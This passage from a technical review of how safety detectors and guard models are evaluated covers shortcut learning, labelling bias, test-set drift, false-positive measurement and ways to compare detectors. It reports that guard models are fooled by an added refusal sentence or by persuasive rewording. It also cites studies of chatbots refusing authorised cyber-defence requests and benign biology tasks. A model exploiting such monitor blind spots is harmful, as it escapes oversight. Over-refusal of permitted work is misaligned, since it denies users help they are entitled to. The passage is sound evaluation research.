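The researchers then took 282 harmful answers from one test set and 394 from another, and added a standard refusal sentence to each without changing the harmful content. They recorded whether this changed the verdicts of nine guard models from six families. For each model, they measured the share of all harmful answers that it had originally flagged but classified as harmless after at least one of three refusal sentences was added. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals.

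These are the results for five of the models on the 282 answers, with the sentence at the beginning:

| Guard model | Original detection rate | Lost with a refusal sentence | Lost with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
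| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard lost more than half of its correct detections. The control figure rules out the possibility that any added sentence would confuse it. The first three models were trained on data in which refusals are almost always harmless. The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2 or data based on it, which contain a wider variety of safe answers, such as warnings and offers of other help. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports training data as the explanation but doesn't prove it. Across the seven guard models not trained on Aegis2 data, the average loss was 16.4%.

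The ordinary test did not reveal this. On unmodified answers, the five models had F1 scores between 73% and 79%, and WildGuard scored slightly higher than both Nemotron models. If refusals are nearly always safe in the test data as well, the shortcut raises the score. Evaluators can find shortcuts like this by changing one feature of an item without changing its correct label, as Feng and colleagues did.

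### Labels only for items that a detector flagged

Evaluators sometimes save work by labeling only the items that at least one detector flagged. This leaves out violations that every detector missed, so if only one detector is used, its measured detection rate is always 100%.

With two detectors, the error in the measured detection rate depends on how many violations both miss. Suppose there are 1,000 violations and each detector catches 800, a true detection rate of 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss 40, and the evaluators find the 960 that at least one detector caught. Each detector's measured rate is then 800 / 960, or 83%. If they share 150 of their 200 misses, the evaluators find only 850 violations, and the measured rate is 94%. Detectors trained on similar data probably share many misses.

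Gao and colleagues disclose this limit. They report an overall recall of 0.86 for assigning the right ethics principles and say that it excludes principles that both models missed, so readers know the true recall could be lower.

Gao and colleagues did label unflagged files for the simpler question of whether a file mentions ethics at all. They sampled 674 of the 5,443 files that at least one of two models had flagged and 381 of the 35,607 that neither had flagged, so each sampled file stands for about 8 files in the first group and about 93 in the second. With the original prompt, recall was 0.86 on the held-out sample, but it fell to 0.35 when they weighted the files to match the whole collection. These figures imply that more than a quarter of the unflagged files mentioned ethics. With a refined prompt, weighted recall was 0.90.

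The remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged items as well, and give each one the weight of the items it represents.

### How long a held-out set lasts

Results on even a perfectly separated test set apply only to the source it came from. Liu ranked 15 detectors on several benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and another agent benchmark. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on the other agent benchmark, while Sheltron went from 20.1% to 95.2%. A company that chose a detector using either benchmark could have picked one that performed poorly on the other.

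Leaving out whole datasets is a harder test, but it can still misjudge how much a detector's performance will drop in real use. *When Benchmarks Lie* warns that it understates the drop if the datasets were built by similar methods, and can be wrong in either direction if they don't resemble real traffic. Traffic also changes as a product gains new kinds of users and people learn what it blocks, and a revised policy can make old labels wrong.

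A developer who hasn't tested a detector on a second source can disclose that. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes a detector for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. Willner, who co-founded the company behind it, writes that he hasn't tested it on a second dataset and expects somewhat lower accuracy there. He adds that an operator could fix any gaps by revising the written policy. But the second dataset would then become validation data, and measuring the revised version would require a third dataset.

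No single refresh interval suits every detector, and certain events matter more than the time elapsed. LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, adds new questions every month so that models are less likely to have trained on them. A detector's test set needs replacing once developers have used its results to change the detector, or once it has become public and a newer model may have trained on it. It needs new labels when the policy changes, and new items, ideally from live traffic, when the detector is applied to a new product or group of users.

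The number of violations a team can label limits how often refreshing the test set is useful. If each batch contains 100 violations and the detection rate is about 90%, a difference between two batches is unlikely to be chance only if it is at least about 8 points. With 400 violations per batch, the threshold is about 4 points. A team that can label only 100 violations a month would learn more from one batch of 400 every four months, with smaller monthly checks for sudden failures. Running each new version of the detector on the previous batch too helps explain a drop. If the detection rate falls only on the new batch, the items have probably changed, or the developers had tuned the detector to the old ones.

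## How should the false-positive rate be measured?

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which acceptable requests the evaluator tests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports very different false-positive rates for one guard model across five public datasets.

| Source of the acceptable prompts | False-positive rate |
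|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 40.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.05% |
| WildGuardMix, the source of the detector's training data | 6.1% |
| ToxicChat, messages from real chatbot users | 5.3% |
| XSTest | 4.0% |

The highest rate is ten times the lowest. XSTest consists of acceptable requests written to look like violations, yet it gave the lowest rate, so a set meant to be hard isn't hard for every detector. Some of the 40.1% probably reflects a difference in policy between the detector and Aegis, because a second version of the detector that learned from Aegis's labels wrongly flagged only 16.5% of the same prompts.

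### Three samples of acceptable requests

A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how often a product will wrongly flag its users, but it contains few alarming requests, so it yields few errors to learn from. A hard benign set, which contains only acceptable requests that look like violations, shows where the detector goes wrong. A sample from one profession shows what users in that profession will experience.

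The three rates are connected. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 15% of alarming-looking acceptable requests and 0.1% of all other acceptable requests. If 1% of acceptable traffic looks alarming, the overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 15\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.25\%.$$

About 60% of the false flags come from that 1% of the traffic. For a security analyst whose requests look alarming half the time, the same detector has a false-positive rate of about 7.5%. All three figures (15%, 0.25% and 7.5%) are correct, and a developer could report any of them.

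Real results show similar gaps. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a detector for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all of it over several passes. With the detector, the model refused 0.74% of prompts from standard reasoning, mathematics and coding tests but 15.56% of the XSTest prompts. Without it, the model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts, so the detector added only about three percentage points.

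The 0.74% isn't the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic either. Mathematics problems and coding exercises contain almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a violation, but real users also ask about medicines, crime novels and passwords, which are easier to mistake for one.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench are built

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 manually written safe prompts, each a single question in English. There are 25 prompts for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private details.

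A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on those 250 safe prompts. To catch such a model, the test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. These 200 prompts are a check on the main result and don't cover the full range of violations.

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. By 2024 the set had become easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of it properly.

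OR-Bench generates its test prompts automatically instead of having people write them. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but look suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they rejected it, another model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the judges found the answer safe. This process produced 80,000 prompts. The benchmark also has a separate set of 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. In early tests, Claude 2.1 had the highest refusal rate on the 80,000 prompts, at 73%.

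Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 hard prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models they tested. The refusal rate on this subset is useful for comparing later models, but not for estimating how often users get refused, because the prompts were chosen for having been refused.

Selecting prompts that models refused also raises the share that are mislabelled. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful. If models refuse 90% of those and 2% of the safe ones, about 45% of all refused prompts would be harmful. A hard benign set built this way may penalise models for correct refusals unless someone rechecks the selected prompts.

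### XSTest results in 2026

XSTest was designed to test chatbots' refusals, but evaluators now also use it to test separate detectors. The guard model that Islam and colleagues tested flagged 4.0% of the safe prompts and 95.5% of the unsafe ones. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for Indian languages, reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% on the safe prompts but an accuracy of only 58.57% on the unsafe ones. The model therefore missed about two-fifths of the unsafe prompts, which is a larger problem than the uncertainty in its false-positive rate. By the rule of three, no errors on 250 prompts would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1.2% on similar prompts.

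In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three broader tests of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%.

A general test set like XSTest may miss the cases that matter most for a narrow policy. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore wrote 1,539 pairs of political prompts, each with one request that should be refused and one on the same subject that should be answered. On test pairs from a separate source, adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of acceptable requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

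The measured false-positive rate also depends on how evaluators identify refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applied two methods to the same answers to XSTest's unsafe prompts. Searching for standard opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while the guard model WildGuard classified 97.5% of the answers as refusals. If the gap were similar on safe prompts, the phrase search could make a cautious model look permissive.

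### Requests from cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, uses one of the few large samples from a single field. The sample contains 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers treated every request as acceptable because the event was authorised. They measured how often three chatbots from 2024 refused the requests, not how often a separate detector flagged them.

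The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates varied even more by type of task than by model.

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

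Requests with attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The only counts that fit these percentages are 36 refusals among 118 requests with such words and 255 among the other 2,272, so only about one in eight refused requests contained them. A classifier that used only these words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.827.

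Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or a defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. They refused 50% of requests that combined such a claim with an attack-related word, but the counts imply there were only ten of these. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they retried only the refused prompts, some of this drop would have happened anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

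In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright refusal", but the paper's figure also includes deflections and vague advice. The researchers counted all of these by searching for set phrases. In a check of 200 answers, the search labelled 50% as refusals and human annotators labelled 35%, so the researchers describe their rates as upper bounds.

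That conclusion doesn't follow. The search flagged half of the checked answers as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so refusals must have been far more common in the sample. The published agreement figures imply that 65 of the 100 flagged answers in the sample were real refusals, and that the search missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If those shares hold in the full set, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals and the search missed about 105 others, which gives a corrected total of 294, or 12.3%. The two kinds of error almost cancel out, but the estimate of missed refusals is based on only five answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

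### Why refusal rates misrank models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts in May 2026. The benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work, but the protein comes from a human (labelled "benign"), a serious pathogen ("borderline"), or an organism or toxin under the strictest controls ("dual-use").

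Each model's summary score is Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. The last column of the table below comes from a separate set of 15 prompts that ask openly for something harmful.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Openly harmful refused |
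|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

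Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%.

J depends on treating the dual-use prompts as violations, which is debatable because many describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. If the openly harmful prompts count as violations instead, Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970. Kimi's J stays below 0.1 either way because its false-positive rate on benign prompts is high.

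The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The published interval for Opus 4.7's rate on benign prompts is 70.8% to 81.6%, based on five trials of each prompt, but repeating a prompt adds little evidence about other prompts. If each of the 47 prompts counted as one independent observation, the interval would be about 63% to 86%.

When the detector is a chatbot, the false-positive rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences, and some refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 37.6% of the benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 for 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for none. The paper's main scoring method leaves refusals out of both the numerator and the denominator, so a harmless sequence that the model refuses to screen doesn't count as a false positive, though the effect on the researcher is the same. The paper also gives results that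 count refusals as flags, which better reflects what users experience.

### Measuring on live traffic without blocking anyone

In a shadow deployment, a detector runs on real traffic and records its verdicts, but the system doesn't act on them. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate of its two-stage system this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same method for software that controls computer networks, and advises running it until the results are stable under different conditions. For a chatbot, those conditions might include school terms, holidays and the launch of a new feature.

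*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a monitor for fabricated content in the output of a working agent system. An earlier offline test had found no false positives, but it included only four benign cases, so the true rate could have been as high as 53%. On the first day of the shadow run, a rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule, and the monitor then flagged nothing for 26 days.

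*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a similar benefit for updates to embodied agents such as robots. Per run, shadow deployment caught an average of 17 departures from policy that tests in an isolated environment had missed.

A shadow run doesn't capture how people react to being blocked. Blocked users often rephrase their requests and retry, which produces more flags than the shadow run recorded. A shadow run also produces verdicts without labels, so it directly measures the flag rate but not the false-positive rate.

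### An upper bound from the flag rate

Even without labels, the flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. The flag rate *f* is the sum of correct flags, π·TPR, and false flags, (1 − π)·FPR. The correct flags can't be negative, so dropping them gives

$$FPR \le \frac{f}{1-\pi}.$$

When violations are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and the bound is almost equal to the flag rate. Suppose a detector flags 3,000 of a million requests, or 0.3%. If at most 1% of requests are violations, the false-positive rate is at most 0.303%. If the limit were 5%, the bound would rise only to 0.316%, so a rough estimate of the base rate is enough. But on a balanced test set, the bound for a detector that flags half the items is 100%, which is uninformative.

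The bound treats every flag as if it were wrong. Reviewing a random sample of flags replaces it with an estimate:

$$FPR = \frac{f\,(1-\text{precision})}{1-\pi}.$$

If reviewers read 300 of the 3,000 flags and find that 250 are wrong, precision is 17% and the false-positive rate is about 0.25%. They would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen acceptable requests to find the same number of false flags. When the flag rate is known and violations are rare, reviewers can therefore estimate the false-positive rate from flagged items alone, but they can't estimate the detection rate this way.

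### Per request and per session

A rate of 0.25% per request sounds negligible, but people send many requests. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of *n* acceptable requests is

$$1-(1-FPR)^n.$$

For 20 requests this is 4.9%, or about one session in twenty. For someone who sends 500 requests a month, it is 71%.

Errors cluster on certain users because a person tends to keep asking about the same subject in the same words. A nurse on a poisons ward will trigger the same false alarm far more often than someone planning a holiday. In the cyber-defence study, the models also refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered prompt.

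Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of users have a false-positive rate of 25%, everyone else has a rate of zero, and all users send the same number of requests. The average is still 0.25%.

| | Independent errors | Errors on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable requests wrongly flagged | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 20-request sessions with a false flag | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| False flags per affected session | 1.0 | 5.0 |

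When false flags cluster on some users, a smaller share of sessions is affected, but those users get about five false flags in almost every session, so the product barely works for them. A company that bans accounts after repeated flags would also ban mostly these innocent users.

Clustering also makes the estimated rate less precise. In this example, 100,000 requests, 20 from each of 5,000 users, provide about as much evidence about the average rate as 17,500 independent requests. Evaluators should therefore calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole users instead of single requests.

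### Groups with high rates

GPT-4's 6.4% refusal rate on XSTest in 2023 came mostly from one type of prompt. It refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details (52%) and fully refused no prompts in seven of the ten types.

Identity terms can have a similar effect. One type of XSTest prompt asks nonsense questions about real groups, such as why gay people can't travel through time. Mistral's 7B model refused none of these 25 questions by default. With added safety instructions, it fully refused six (24%) and partly refused four (16%), compared with a full-refusal rate of 9.6% across all safe prompts. This shows that the instructions made the model more sensitive to questions that mention these groups, but not how often members of the groups are refused in their own conversations. The sample of 25 prompts is also small.

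Differences between tasks can be just as large. In RefusalBench, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Their average across all benign tasks was 43.8%, far from the rate that researchers working on either task would encounter.

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 98% of acceptable requests are in a chatbot's main language, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and 2% are in another language, with a rate of 5%. The average is 0.3%, although speakers of the second language get false flags 25 times as often. A random sample of 10,000 acceptable requests would contain only about 200 in that language, with about ten false flags among them, so the group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%.

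Sampling the group separately gives a more precise estimate of its false-positive rate. With 2,000 acceptable requests in the second language, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6%. The evaluator can still calculate the overall average by weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic. If the evaluator doesn't know in advance which groups are affected, sorting false flags by user and subject is a good way to find them.

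## How can two detectors be compared?

Two detectors can be almost equally accurate even if one wrongly flags more benign items and the other misses more harmful ones. On Safety-Flag, Hu's test built from seven datasets, Qwen2.5-32B classified 86.4% of items correctly and GPT-5.4-mini 85.6%. Qwen wrongly flagged 18.6% of benign items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%.

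In a million requests, 1% of them violations, Qwen would wrongly flag about 184,000 acceptable requests and miss about 870 violations. GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly flag about 96,000 and miss about 1,940. A company that compared the two detectors only on accuracy would rate them as equal.

### Opposite errors in Safety-Flag

Hu took 198 to 200 items from each dataset, about half of them harmful, and gave every general-purpose model the same items and instructions. Each model also had to state its confidence in its verdict. The datasets range from XSTest's questions that sound alarming but are harmless to ToxiGen's statements about social groups.

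| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (not ranked) | 86.4% | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything, while OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items. Which one looks better depends on the summary score. OLMo has a much higher macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one with harmful items as the positive class and one with benign items. Llama has a higher ordinary F1 (0.67 against 0.59, calculated from the average error rates above), but flagging everything would also score 0.67. OLMo is more accurate here, but Llama would be more accurate on a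 test set in which more than about 62% of the items were harmful.

Some comparisons don't depend on the summary score. If one detector has both a lower false-positive rate and a lower miss rate than another, it makes fewer errors of each kind at any base rate. Gemma beats Llama on both rates, and Qwen2.5-32B beats Mistral on both. Gemma has a slightly lower miss rate than Qwen2.5-32B but a higher false-positive rate, so neither beats the other on both.

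A model's average can also hide differences between datasets. OLMo wrongly flagged 1% of benign items from ToxiGen and 41% of those from Aegis, where it made more false alarms than misses. Mistral missed 38% of harmful items from BeaverTails and 4% of those from Aegis, but it also wrongly flagged 65% of benign items from Aegis.

Error rates depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and reran four models on three datasets. On ETHICS, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the others before the swap, but missed 2% and flagged 73% after it. On XSTest, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33%, which is still high, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. Much of Llama's poor performance therefore came from its threshold for flagging rather than an inability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

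Hu also ran four guard models, on the six datasets other than ETHICS:

| Detector | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

All four guard models had lower false-positive rates than the general-purpose average, but Llama-3.1-8B inflates that average. Without it, the average is about 23%. OLMo's rate of 11% is lower than those of WildGuard and Aegis. ShieldGemma had a low false-positive rate but the highest miss rate of the four, partly because its policy is narrow. WildGuard and Aegis look better balanced, but their training data overlap with the datasets of the same names.

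The five ranked models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several generations old. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and in mixed numerical precision. The results are good evidence that detectors can err in opposite directions, but they give a company little basis for choosing a current model.

### The ROC curve and the precision-recall curve

Hu's error rates describe each model at one threshold. If a detector produces scores, evaluators can compare it with another at every threshold.

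Suppose a detector scores nine requests. The four violations get 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and the five acceptable requests get 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Acceptable requests flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 67% |
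| 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

These rows are the points (0%, 50%), (20%, 75%), (40%, 100%) and (100%, 100%) on the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left edge, while the curve of a detector that scores items at random follows the diagonal.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the fraction of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a violation and an acceptable request in which the violation scores higher. The violations with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all five acceptable requests, the one with 0.70 outscores four, and the one with 0.50 outscores three. The AUC is therefore 17/20, or 0.85.

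The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. Here, precision is 100% at a detection rate of 50%, 75% at 75%, and 67% at 100%, and it falls to 44% when the detector flags everything. If the test contained ten copies of each acceptable request, the ROC curve would stay the same, but precision at the 0.65 threshold would fall from 75% to 23% (3 of 13 flags correct). Evaluators therefore have to recalculate a precision-recall curve from a balanced test set for the base rate they expect in use.

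### Equal AUC, different detectors

Most of the ROC curve covers thresholds that no chatbot could use. The part below a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes up a thousandth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC.

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both have an AUC of 0.90. Detector A recognises 80% of violations almost perfectly and is no better than chance on the rest. Detector B ranks every violation above the lowest-scoring 80% of acceptable requests, but can't distinguish violations from the other 20%. A's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0%, 0%) to (0.1%, 80%) to (100%, 100%), and B's from (0%, 0%) to (20%, 100%) to (100%, 100%).

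| False-positive rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 violations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each detector wrongly flags 999 acceptable requests. A catches 800 violations, for a precision of 44%, while B catches 5, for a precision of 0.5%. B is the better detector only if a false-positive rate above about 17% is tolerable, as it might be when a flag only triggers a second check.

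Few test sets are large enough to measure detectors at very low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 acceptable requests produce only about ten false positives. Safety-Flag has about 700 benign items, so a single false positive puts the measured rate above 0.1%.

### Comparison at the same false-positive rate

A fairer comparison sets each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then compares detection rates. Mishra and colleagues used this method in October 2026 to compare detectors that use a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals. They point out that if the false-positive rate isn't fixed, any detector can catch more violations by flagging more often.

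A model's refusals have no threshold to adjust, so the detectors were adjusted to match each model's refusal rate on benign prompts. The test covered 15 open models and 2,248 reworded prompts, 1,712 harmful and 536 benign. The rewording made harmful requests look more innocent and benign ones more alarming. The median model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

The table gives medians over the 15 models. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of the activations instead.

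| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Gain over refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | +6.8 |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% | +1.2 |
| Linear probe, end of the user's prompt | 31.5% | −2.0 |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 23.9% | −11.7 |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's prompt | 22.5% | −10.2 |

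The gain of 7.4 points is the median of the 15 separate gains. It is smaller than the gap between the column medians, 43.9% and 32.1%, because the median model isn't the same one in each column. The median gain better summarizes what a typical model would gain.

The gain can only come from prompts that the model answered. At the median, the version of Latent Guard that reads activations just before the reply missed 6% of the prompts the model had refused, which subtracted about 2 points (0.32 × 6%). It flagged 18% of the prompts the model had answered, which added about 12 points (0.68 × 18%). But the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a set phrase. In an audit of 135 replies counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words, so much of the apparent gain probably comes from how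 the study counted refusals.

Of the 38 activation-based detectors in the study, every one with a clear gain also tracked the individual model's decision to refuse. Those mostly independent of that decision caught about as many harmful prompts as the refusals did, or fewer. Neither group would therefore give a company much of a second opinion on its model.

The choice of benign prompts can reverse the result of a matched comparison. When the threshold was set only on benign prompts with alarming words, the linear probe in the table caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around safety training), while refusal flagged 4%. When the threshold was set only on those jailbreak-style prompts, the probe caught 8 percentage points fewer of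 the harmful prompts than refusal did.

Thresholds set on plain requests were also unreliable. Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged harmless plain requests at the same rate as the models refused them, about 1%. They then applied the same thresholds to reworded requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the harmless reworded requests and the probe flagged 35%, while the models themselves refused 4.5%.

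The thresholds also rest on few cases. The median detector falsely flagged only about 24 of the 536 benign prompts, so its true false-positive rate could be from about 3% to 7%. The test can't show how the detectors compare at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because even one false flag among 536 prompts exceeds that rate. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and other models generated and checked the alarming prompts with little human review.

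A matched comparison also doesn't show whether a detector's usual threshold works. Persuasive wording barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful requests against benign ones, lowering its AUC by at most 0.03. But when the requests it had flagged in plain form were reworded persuasively, it flagged only 11% of them. Evaluators therefore need both the matched comparison and the error rates at the threshold the product will use.

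### Is the difference larger than chance?

When two detectors judge the same items, only the items on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose one detector catches 320 of 400 violations and another catches 305 at the same false-positive rate. The evidence for which detector catches more violations then comes from the violations that only one of them caught.

| Caught only by the first | Caught only by the second | Chance of a gap at least this large if they are equally good |
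|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 75 | 60 | 23% |

The detection rates are 80% and 76% in both rows. In the top row, the detectors nearly always agree, and the first catches 20 of the 25 violations they disagree on, which is unlikely to be luck. In the bottom row, they disagree on 135 violations, so the first could easily catch 15 more than the second by luck. The detection rates alone don't distinguish these cases, so evaluators should publish each detector's verdict on each item, as Hu does.

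### Newer comparisons of guard models

Safety-Flag includes only a small part of the guard models available. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. It also tested the guard models on chatbots' answers and on reasoning traces, the text that some models write before answering. Three language models labelled the items by majority vote. People labelled the items for which no model in the majority could quote valid evidence.

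PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 on prompts, at 91.2%, with a false-positive rate of 9.1% and a miss rate of 9.6%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best F1 on reasoning traces, at 84.3%, wrongly flagging 15.8% of safe traces and missing 13.7% of unsafe ones. Both balance the two kinds of error far better than most models in Safety-Flag, but a 9% false-positive rate would still be much too high for refusing requests in ordinary traffic.

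The ranking depends on what the detector has to judge. WildGuard scored higher than Octopus, a guard model from Alibaba, on prompts (86.4% to 82.6%) but lower on reasoning traces (59.6% to 80.1%). Octopus had an advantage because its developers trained it on data from S-Eval, which also supplied TRACE's unsafe prompts. The safe prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so a detector could do well partly by telling the two sources apart.

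Safety-Flag and TRACE both find that Llama Guard 3 8B errs towards missing violations, but they disagree on ShieldGemma. In Safety-Flag, the 9B version flagged 3.8% of benign items and missed half of the harmful ones. In TRACE, ShieldGemma wrongly flagged safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. Its F1 on prompts was 60.5%, below the 73% that flagging every prompt would score. An F1 that low, with the high recall and low precision that TRACE reports, implies a false-positive rate of roughly half or more.

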